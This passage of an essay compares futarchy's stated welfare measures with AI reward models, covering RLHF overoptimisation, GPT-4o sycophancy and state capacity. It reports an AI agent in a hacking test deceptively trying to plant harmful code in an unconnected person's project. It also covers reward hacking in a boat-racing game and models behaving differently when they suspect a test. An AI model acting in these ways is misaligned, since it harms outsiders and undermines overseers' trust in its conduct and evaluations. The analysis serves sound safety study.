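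Even an honest measure contains errors, and Hanson accepts that policies chosen to raise W will tend to raise the errors in it too. He thinks this is manageable, as it is for firms that pay their managers by results. He also denies that futarchy must neglect whatever is hard to measure. A fixed salary may suit the teachers in Holmström and Milgrom's example because they dislike risk and do much of their work unobserved. Speculators care much less about risk, so W can include noisy measures, such as independent commissions' rankings of the beauty and comfort of city centres.

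This is a good answer if the errors are random, because they average out, but it is weaker if somebody can push them in one direction. Unlike the speculators, the mayors and builders who carry out the approved policies do work that others can't see, and they would soon learn what the commissions like.

Small decisions are also difficult, because a single stadium will not visibly change national welfare. Hanson would let the markets approve general rules for judging such choices by narrower measures, such as regional welfare or the stadium's own profits. This is practical, but a profit measure may leave out effects on the neighbours even if W includes them, and the national markets would usually have evaluated only the general rule.

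### A veto based on next year's goal

Hanson calls an unintended consequence of oversimplifying some aspect of people's values in W a "bug." Representatives can correct a bug by voting to change the definition, but by then a policy may have done harm that is hard to undo. He therefore adds a second test. A policy that passes under today's definition still fails if another market clearly estimates that it would lower welfare as representatives will define it after a delay of, say, one year.

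Suppose W counts medical treatment but omits prevention, and someone proposes closing vaccination clinics to pay for hospital beds. Under today's definition, expected welfare is 0.62 with the closures and 0.60 without them. If W included prevention, the figures would be 0.54 and 0.60. A doctor who spots the omission can bet on it in the second market. If traders see an 80 percent chance that representatives will add prevention within the year, the price with the closures is

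0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.556

This is well below 0.60, so the clinics stay open. If the chance of a correction were only 10 percent, the price would be 0.612 and the closures would go ahead. The two sides are equal at a 25 percent chance. A veto requires a clear gap, so the chance must be somewhat higher than 25 percent to block the closures.

The veto therefore catches flaws that voters will soon recognise and correct. Many omissions from a measure are like this, especially if they are easy to explain. But the veto will usually miss a flaw that takes twenty years to become visible.

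It does almost nothing about flawed values, because the second market forecasts what representatives will decide, whether or not they are right. A trader who thinks the upstream legislature is wrong to ignore the farmers can't make money from that opinion unless she also expects the legislature to change its mind within the year. Futarchy may not do much to change minds, either. In reply to the worry that people enjoy their political illusions, Hanson says that prices need not come with an explanation of the speculators' reasoning, and that news media could avoid explaining it to viewers who would rather not know. If the media did avoid it, fewer voters would find out what their measure omits.

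The veto can even do harm if the goal is about to get worse. Suppose W gives a minority full weight today, but traders expect the next legislature to remove that weight. A programme that helps the minority might score 0.62 under the present definition, against 0.60 without it, but 0.59 against 0.60 under the coming one. If the gap under the coming definition is clear, the veto blocks the programme while the better definition is still in force. Hanson acknowledges a related problem, that the veto might give more power to representatives with private information about how the definition is likely to change. He thinks this may be acceptable in order to avoid bugs.

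### The objections of 2021

In 2021, critics of futarchy argued that the more an official measure includes, the easier it is for interested parties to manipulate. Life expectancy and GDP are fairly hard to falsify but leave out much of what people care about. Surveys of how satisfied people are with their lives include more, but firms could bribe pollsters or run campaigns that change what people mean by "seven out of ten".

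The critics illustrated this with American colleges that cared only about their place in an official ranking. The colleges might pay people to apply just to reject them, and hire random people to teach one small class each. A committee could keep improving the ranking, but if it switched to ranking colleges by graduates' earnings, a college might close every department except engineering and computer science.

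Hanson expects representatives to build the measure gradually, starting with something like GDP and considering proposed changes one at a time. Supporters and opponents of a change would point to real or hypothetical choices where the new definition does better or worse than the old one. This process, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's repeated updating of a machine's goal, works only if people can keep pace with the changes.

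Another objection was that futarchy lacks sanity checks. Once the markets clearly approve a proposal, no minister or second chamber has to ask whether it is absurd. Under Hanson's design, courts can reject a policy that violates constitutional rights, but they have no general power to reject one for being cruel or foolish. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that organisations whose goal is to raise the price of their own token need human reviewers to screen proposals, and that others must then trust those reviewers with this power.

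Futarchy may also dilute responsibility. Voters can blame a legislator who votes for a dam. Under futarchy, the representatives only define W and the traders only predict it, so both can say the decision wasn't theirs. But a legislator in an ordinary democracy can support the dam without saying how much the farmers count. Under futarchy, their weight would be a published number, and anyone who voted to make it zero would have to defend that.

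Hanson's general reply is that every system of government has to weigh values against one another somehow, and futarchy leaves that to democracy. This is a good answer to the fear that futarchy would have worse goals than existing democracies, but it does not address the concern about amplification, which assumes that the goals stay the same.

Writing the weights down might also change them, for better or worse. The 2021 critics thought people could build identities around an official list of values and resist changing it, even after learning that it left someone out. They also recognised that an explicit procedure for revising a society's goals could be a serious improvement.

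### Optimism: value locked as the goal

The best-documented trials come from cryptocurrency, where many projects are run as DAOs, or decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members use tokens to make decisions. In *Futarchy, Today*, Hajjar (2024) divides these experiments into those that try to raise the price of the organisation's token and those that try to raise some other chosen metric. Hajjar's company, Butter, built the markets for a trial of the second kind at Optimism, which helps run the Superchain, a family of linked blockchains.

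The organisation's goal for that season was to increase total value locked, the dollar value of assets users have deposited in projects on the Superchain. The forecasters and the existing Grants Council each chose five of 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The forecasters estimated how much each project's value locked would rise between 20 March and 12 June 2025 if it received a grant, and the five with the highest estimates won. The forecasters traded with play money, and the most successful could earn OP.

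Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters, after 4,122 suspected bots were removed, and 5,898 trades. The forecasters and the council chose two of the same projects. Value locked grew by about $32.5 million more in the forecasters' five projects than in the council's five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five.

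The forecasters predicted that their five choices would gain about $239 million in total, but the projects gained about $31 million. Optimism suggests that this was partly because the forecasters bet play money, so they risked no real money by inflating their predictions. But to choose grants, they only had to rank the projects correctly. Overestimating every project by the same factor would not have changed which five they chose. They chose the two best performers, but also the worst of all the projects that either method picked.

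The trial also revealed problems with the goal, which better forecasting would not have solved. A critic from the Grants Council pointed out in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that Balancer & Beets had lost value when measured in ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Suppose a project holds 10,000 ether at $2,000 each, and its users withdraw 1,000 while the price rises to $2,600. The project has lost a tenth of its deposits, but a perfect forecaster would still have recommended it because its value locked in dollars rose from $20 million to $23.4 million.

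The goal also did not separate a grant's effect from growth that would have happened anyway. Hanson's rule compares welfare with and without a policy, whereas this trial ranked projects only by their expected growth with a grant. A project that would grow by $40 million with or without a grant would therefore rank above one that would grow by $10 million with a grant and not at all without it. One participant in the discussion of *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions* thought the format favoured mature projects, which may need grants the least.

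In a follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cut-off. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant. Grants at first appeared to increase value locked, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects and seventeen unfunded ones, a real effect would have been hard to detect.

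The measure's definition caused confusion. Forecasters predicted the highest figure, $59 million, for Rocket Pool, and the council ranked it second, but its official figure stayed at zero. Rocket Pool had apparently been encouraging people to use its token across the Superchain, while the measure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself.

Before trading began, a participant called joanbp objected in *Futarchy experiment* that the contest rewarded forecasters for finding the projects most likely to grow, however manipulative, rather than those they would like to see thrive. Joanbp wanted metrics on which even overwhelming success would be good, so that people would be glad to see others game them. An organiser agreed with that aim and replied that the metric came from the goal the collective had adopted for the season. Futarchy is supposed to work that way, but the reply did not resolve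 joanbp's objection to the goal itself.

### MetaDAO: the token price as the goal

MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, uses the price of a token as its measure of welfare. For each proposal, the token trades in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and the proposal passes if the price in the pass market is higher, usually by a set margin. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives an example in which the average pass price must be at least 3 percent above the average fail price. In 2024, according to Cryptonewz (2024), MetaDAO's founders proposed selling a couple of million dollars' worth of its META token to pay for engineers, office space and other costs. META traded at $435 in the pass market and $386 in the fail market, a gap of about 13 percent, and the sale went ahead.

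Markets of this type are still small. According to *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026) by Galaxy, a firm that invests in digital assets, they controlled $50.5 million across 22 organisations. They also leave out the vote on values in Hanson's design. Members only bet on beliefs when a proposal comes up, because the token price is already the goal. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns more generally that a handful of people might determine the values built into a futarchy decision, even if members approve the use of futarchy in a routine vote.

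For some decisions the token price is a reasonable goal. In October 2025 traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new META to two venture capital firms at a discount of roughly 30 percent. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the sale would have created about 1.47 million tokens at $4.08 each. META was trading at around $6 before the result, so the discount was worth about $2.8 million. Existing holders had the most to lose, and the token price was a fair measure of their interests. The price rose by more than 16 percent when the proposal failed.

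Ranger Finance, a trading company, raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. Token holders accused its team of misrepresenting the business before the sale, and in March they used MetaDAO's markets to liquidate its treasury. More than $5 million went back to the holders, but SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that the company later closed without fully paying its employees, contributors and suppliers.

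The liquidation was one of several causes. Payments were already late before the company raised the money, the sale itself had been delayed, and the theft of about $285 million from a partner platform drained further capital. If the accusations were true, the investors also had a strong claim to their money. But the traders had reason to consider other people's claims only as far as they affected the token. Even a perfect prediction of the price would have left the staff no better off. Ordinary insolvency law deals with such claims through a constraint that creditors are generally paid before shareholders, whatever that does to the value of the shares.

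Even for an organisation that cares only about money, the token price can be the wrong goal. Galaxy's *Prediction Markets' Next Frontier* points out that the price is a useful guide only if the token's value depends on the outcome in question. Holders of a blockchain's token can't use its price to decide which applications deserve grants if the applications' success doesn't affect the token's value. Galaxy also considers these markets less suitable when the goal includes things that can't be priced, such as social capital.

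MetaDAO's founders have little reason to consider anything but the token's price either. According to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*, they receive, in addition to their salaries, 2 percent of the token supply for each $1 billion increase in its market value, up to 10 percent. The organisation also engaged Hanson as an adviser for 0.1 percent of the supply.

### A sacred goal

Hanson has recently proposed giving about 30 percent of the weight in a futarchy's measure to a long-term "sacred" goal, one that people revere and are reluctant to trade away, and the rest to more ordinary things. Such a goal could bring the distant future into decisions that would otherwise leave it out because of discounting, and reverence for the goal might stop representatives from cutting its weight whenever money was short.

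Suppose L is an ordinary measure of welfare, S is progress toward the sacred goal, and both run from 0 to 1. The nation's measure is then

W = 0.7 × L + 0.3 × S

A policy that raises S by 0.10 and lowers L by 0.04 changes W by 0.030 − 0.028 = 0.002, a slight improvement that may be too small to be clear. The nation would give up as much as 0.43 of a point of ordinary welfare for each point of progress.

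The sacred goal's influence depends on how much policies can change S, as well as on its 30 percent weight. If most policies can change L by only 0.01 but can change S by 0.05, those changes move W by 0.007 and 0.015, so S will determine which policy is chosen in most conflicts. If hardly any policy can change S within the traders' lifetimes, S will have almost no effect on the choice. Representatives would have to predict which policies people will invent before they could know how much influence they were giving S.

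The larger risk is that the sacred goal is a bad one. A nation could revere its own permanent supremacy as easily as the survival of humanity, and the markets would select policies equally well for either goal. The veto would offer little protection, because it works only when traders expect representatives to revise the definition soon, and people are slow to revise what they hold sacred.

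## AI systems that optimise a stated objective

Futarchy depends on representatives writing down the nation's goal. AI developers have often tried to write down goals for machines, with mixed results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling round the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. They think mistakes like this are routine and largely unavoidable, because designers can't foresee every situation and don't know how to express some of what they care about in a form a machine can learn from.

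With a chatbot, even stating the objective is difficult, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore usually have the system learn its goal from people's choices.

### From people's choices to a model's behaviour

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model that can already write fluently produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a single score. If answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the reward model predicts that a person will choose a with probability

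e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 73 percent for an answer one point ahead and 95 percent for an answer three points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Either way, the reward model's score is the system's stated goal, although nobody has put it into words.

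The measure may be incomplete because people choose answers that flatter them or sound confident over answers that would serve them better, especially when checking an answer takes much longer than reading it. The reward model may also score answers inaccurately when they are unlike the ones it was trained on.

Flawed values can enter through the choice of raters and the instructions they receive. If a company asked only citizens of the upstream country to compare answers about dams, an accurate reward model would learn to give the farmers' losses no weight, and more comparisons from the same people would only make it match their values more closely. Whoever controls the language model can later change its goals without building a new institution, by training it again with a different reward, and it will keep most of its skill.

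### When the raters disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score even if the people who compared the answers wanted different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that these scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

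One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Students from poor families need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for low-income students. The chatbot can give essay advice alone, essay advice with a paragraph about the grant, or the grant paragraph alone. Richer students prefer the answers in that order. Poorer students prefer the combined answer, then the grant paragraph alone, then essay advice alone.

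| Answer | Borda count if 60% of raters are richer | Borda count if 80% are richer |
|---|---|---|
| Essay advice alone | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Essay advice and the grant | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The grant alone | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When richer students make up 60 percent of raters, essay advice alone beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, so its count is 0.6. The combined answer is preferred to essay advice alone by 40 percent of raters and to the grant alone by everyone, so its count is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. Training therefore favours the combined answer, although most raters would rather not have the extra paragraph. Without the grant-only answer, which nobody ranks first, essay advice alone would win. The system's goal depends partly on which answers the developers showed raters.

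Once richer students make up more than two thirds of the raters, the answer with only essay advice ranks first, and training removes any mention of the grant. Suppose the paragraph about the grant inconveniences a richer student by 1 unit and benefits a poorer one by 50. If 80 percent of the students are richer, including it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2. The comparisons don't show this, because people say which answer they prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. They also warn against just giving strong preferences more weight, since a small group with extreme preferences could then dominate.

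Raters can also gain by lying. In the 60 percent case, if slightly more than a third of the richer students claimed to prefer the grant alone to the combined answer, the combined answer's count would drop below 0.6 and the richer students would get their way.

The chatbot's score is an incomplete measure of what the company wanted if the company meant to help every student. In that case, recruiting more poor students as raters would bring the score closer to that aim. If the company cared only about pleasing most of its customers, the score already measures that. A different voting rule would change who loses, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that any coherent way of combining people's preferences requires a judgement about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with that judgement.

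Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict a range of likely scores for each answer, and being cautious where the range is wide. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the data didn't show which standard each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the cautious version. Caution reduced accuracy in judging helpfulness only from 68 to 66 percent.

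### Pushing the score too far

Even when the raters agree, a reward model learns from limited data and makes errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a system optimises an imperfect score more strongly. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers from GPT-3 models for the proxies' scores and compared those scores with the gold model's.

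They measured the strength of optimisation by a distance, d, which shows how far the system's answers have moved from those it originally gave. Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4. The gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

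Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors counteract that improvement. The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, much like true value in the health ministry's budget. Random errors alone, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, would not cause this fall.

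With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and returns to zero at a distance of 5. Reaching the peak would require choosing from about 1,400 answers, and losing the whole gain would require about 200 billion, so best-of-n sampling is unlikely to leave users worse off than no optimisation. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step of training starts from where the previous one ended. Its gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

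Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the test to 60,000.

Within the range they tested, the quality of the goal mattered a lot, but the ability of the system pursuing it made little difference to the damage. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores, and proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. But when they replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger model gained less from the training, mainly because it already wrote better answers. Penalising the system for moving too far from its starting point worked no better than stopping the training early, although they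 suspected that this result depended on their settings.

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. One suspected cause was that the models learned to write longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

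Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how hard developers can safely push, given the amount of data they have. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the developers allow, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

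√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K, the divergence, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons, sets the limit. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the system is mostly exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps, but slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 percent. The formula fitted the peak scores closely for every size of proxy, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest one.

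Aouad and colleagues also list several ways to reduce the decline, including a 2025 method by Audrey Huang and others that makes the system discount uncertain scores more heavily. They have not yet tested their formula on human preferences. In all these experiments except the one judged by GPT-4, a gold model supplies the answers treated as correct. The experiments therefore mainly show how far a proxy departs from that model, and can't show whether the model itself was right.

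### Two systems that optimised for approval

In early 2023, Twitter's default timeline ranked posts by how likely each user was to like, reply to, share or otherwise engage with them. Smitha Milli and others (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the top posts in each user's engagement timeline and the latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users answered questions about roughly ten posts of each kind, including how angry the author was, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

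Posts in the engagement timeline expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological timeline, and 0.24 more hostility to the other political side. Among political posts, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological timeline. The algorithm's political posts also made readers feel worse about the other side.

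Users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's posts to the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, which Twitter could have cited as proof of success. But they liked the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a fair guide to most of what users wanted, but not to their preferences about political posts.

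Milli and others then reordered the posts by what each user said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but the new order may also have favoured posts that agreed with the user's politics. Asking users brought the stated goal closer to their values, but some may have wanted to hear mainly from their own side. The audit recorded reactions to single posts, so it could not show how this ranking would affect a country over several years.

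OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI described its mistake in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects the result. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

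OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the new model's flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decide a release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The episode shows why a good score can be weak evidence of a good goal. The trial measured roughly the same thing as the new reward signal, so it was likely to miss the same problems.

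*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes an experiment by Ibrahim and others in which people used either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic one became less satisfied with their face-to-face social life and were more likely to return to the chatbot. This suggests that people may keep choosing a flattering chatbot even when it does them some harm. A company that counted return visits would have recorded the more sycophantic chatbot as an improvement.

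### Whether abler systems pursue a goal more consistently

Ruan and colleagues argue that AI "scales the objectives embedded within it", so a narrow goal does more damage as systems improve. Their argument assumes that more capable systems pursue their goals consistently. If their failures are mostly random, these systems might make scattered mistakes rather than persistently pursue a narrow goal.

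Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in a model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, all its error is bias. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, most of its error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error due to variance. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

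The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain this pattern. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

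Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

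Averaging several answers reduces the scatter, but a system that acts in the world usually can't undo a step and average ten attempts. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced.

The paper also included a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by how coherent they seemed. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, and this was also true among organisations. This is weak evidence about institutions, since a large ministry may look incoherent from outside just because it does many things.

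More importantly for flawed goals, the tasks in the study had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training goals matched them well. They divide bias into one part from failing to pursue the training goal and another from the goal being wrong. Greater capability can reduce the first part and the variance, but it does not correct the goal. Suppose each part of the bias is 1 and the variance is 4. The total error is (1 + 1)² + 4 = 8, half of it systematic. If a better model reduces the failure to pursue the goal to 0.1 and the variance to 0.2, the error falls to 1.1² + 0.2 = 1.41, about 86 percent of it systematic. The researchers worry about this outcome where developers specify goals badly.

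The better model is still an improvement in this example because its total error is much smaller. That could change if more capable systems also acted on a larger scale, as in the vector model.

### A test task that left out other people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that AI agents being tested for hacking ability had taken unauthorised action against people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* records this in 10 of the 122 attempts at the task, which were made by several models. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to see what they could do.

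In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to place harmful code in a software project whose maintainer was unconnected to the test, and used deception to try to get the code accepted. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Nobody had told the model to do this, so the case differs from one in which an agent carries out an employer's harmful orders. The task rewarded obtaining protected information and gave no weight to the maintainer's interests. The people who set the task did care about outsiders, so its objective was an incomplete measure of what they valued. The model put the omitted interests at risk in pursuing that objective, as the omitted-attribute theorem would lead us to expect.

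Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model had simply misunderstood, since it had often described the maintainer as a simulated character. They replayed the situation without an internet connection and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some replays they let the model continue, and in others they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

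After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Greater knowledge of the harm had almost no effect on what it did, much as the upstream legislature read an accurate forecast and built the dams anyway. Unlike the legislature, whose position was consistent, Mythos 5 judged the attack to be wrong when asked but carried it out when working on the task, perhaps because its safety training had carried over to direct questions better than to long and difficult tasks. The researchers could not test that explanation without details of the training.

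Its reasoning was also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model they tested. Anthropic reviewed separate incidents and found that Claude similarly tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

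Some evidence suggests that greater capability made matters worse. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5 engaged in this motivated reasoning more often than less capable models from the same company. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. Such an attack also takes persistence over many steps, which a weaker model might not manage. Hägele and colleagues would have predicted random scatter on a task this long, but the model's behaviour was far from random.

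But capability can't be the whole explanation. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, and Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays. This suggests that training can separate skill at a task from willingness to harm others in pursuit of it.

It is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to ordinary use, because Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness in its reasoning that its alignment might be under test. Models that suspect a test generally don't attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may account for part of the difference. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its behaviour there to be very informative.

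## What effective states did under different rulers

AI agents have existed for only a few years, but governments have a long record of carrying out orders, sometimes under successive rulers who wanted opposite things. *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* (Dincecco and Wang, 2022) defines state capacity as a state's ability to achieve its intended policy goals, whatever they are. By this definition, a state that vaccinates every child can have the same capacity as one that expels every member of a minority. Researchers can't observe capacity directly, so they infer it from signs such as how much tax a state collects, how accurately its census records people's ages, or how many post offices it runs in each county.

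Aid agencies and rich countries spend heavily on building state capacity in other countries. The World Bank lists almost 900 projects with that aim, and the United States began a $150 billion effort in Afghanistan. In *The Cost of State-Building*, Heldring (2025) asks what happens to such investments when a government's goals change.

He contrasts two views. The optimistic one, which goes back to Max Weber, is that strong bureaucracies restrain abusive politicians. Officials who believe in their agency's mission work less hard once its leaders abandon it, and some care about the citizens they serve as well as the politicians they report to. Weber's impartial official should delay or refuse illegal orders.

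On the cautionary view, state capacity serves whoever rules, so people have reason to resist building it. The anthropologist Pierre Clastres described Amazonian societies that chose not to build a state because they expected its rulers to abuse their power. In England, similar fears about a census proposed in 1753 helped delay the first one until 1801. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson derived a related result about taxation, that a government has less reason to improve the tax system if it expects its opponents to inherit it.

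### Deportations on either side of an old border

From 1808, Prussia gave its towns elected councils and wide freedom to run their own affairs. A Bavarian edict of the same year forbade municipalities to hire any staff without approval, and Mecklenburg kept an essentially feudal administration until the early twentieth century. After Prussia unified Germany in 1871, all these places answered to one national government, but Heldring expected the formerly Prussian ones to have more effective local governments.

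The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, directed the mass deportation of German Jews that began in 1941. Historians disagree about how much local officials contributed, but in Leipzig they contributed a great deal. In January 1942 the mayor called together the heads of the police, finance and labour offices to prepare for a transport. The city provided a school gymnasium as a collection point and later provided trams. Its officials also corrected the list of deportees, adding names they thought were missing and removing people they believed had died.

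Heldring compared about 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of Prussia's former borders. He took into account how many Jews lived in each in 1939, the local Nazi vote, and the presence of the Gestapo and of party members in local government. He reports that the authorities deported 36 percent more Jews from the formerly Prussian municipalities. His main estimate is on a logarithmic scale, however, and converting it exactly gives about 45 percent, or 126 people instead of 88 in an otherwise average municipality.

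Before Prussia existed, the two sides of its later borders had similar terrain, city growth and medieval pogroms, which suggests that the borders didn't follow some older difference between them. In the twentieth century, the two sides also had similar Jewish populations and Nazi votes. Prussia gained some of its land by accident. In 1614 the ruler of Cleve died without a male heir, and the territory passed to Brandenburg, the future centre of Prussia 400 kilometres away, through his daughter's marriage. Heldring reached the same conclusion when he kept only accidental acquisitions on the Prussian side.

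He then used records of 425 transports to compare stops on the same train, so the route, staff and capacity were the same. After adjusting for how many Jews still lived at each place, he reports 74 percent more deportees from formerly Prussian stops. This is another logarithmic estimate, and the exact conversion is more than twice as many. The estimate is so large partly because it covers all of Germany, including the biggest cities. Without Berlin, it is close to the estimate from the border.

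### Separating execution from motive

A town might deport more people because its officials were more efficient or because its inhabitants hated Jews more. To tell these apart, Heldring collected 744 anti-Semitic incidents from before the Nazis took power in 1933, including beatings, public humiliations and attacks on shops. Most of the attackers were party thugs, such as the SA's brownshirts, whom local government did not systematically help or hinder. If the Prussian side had been more hostile to Jews, it should have had more attacks, but he found no difference between the two sides.

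Ordinary services did differ, and by similar amounts before and after 1933. Formerly Prussian municipalities raised more tax per person, by about half a standard deviation, in both 1929 and 1936. They also provided unemployment support to more people under both governments, did better at services such as road building and refuse collection, and were less likely to send out-of-date figures to the national statistical yearbook. Officials who kept their records current for the yearbook could also produce a current list of Jewish residents.

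These comparisons separate execution from motive. Both sides of the border received the same orders from the same national government, so the orders can't explain the gap in deportations. Hatred doesn't explain it well either, because the two sides had similar levels of street violence when officials were not involved. The known difference is that the formerly Prussian side had long been better at carrying out policy. In the vector model, the Nazis changed the direction for every town at once, and the formerly Prussian towns moved further in the new direction.

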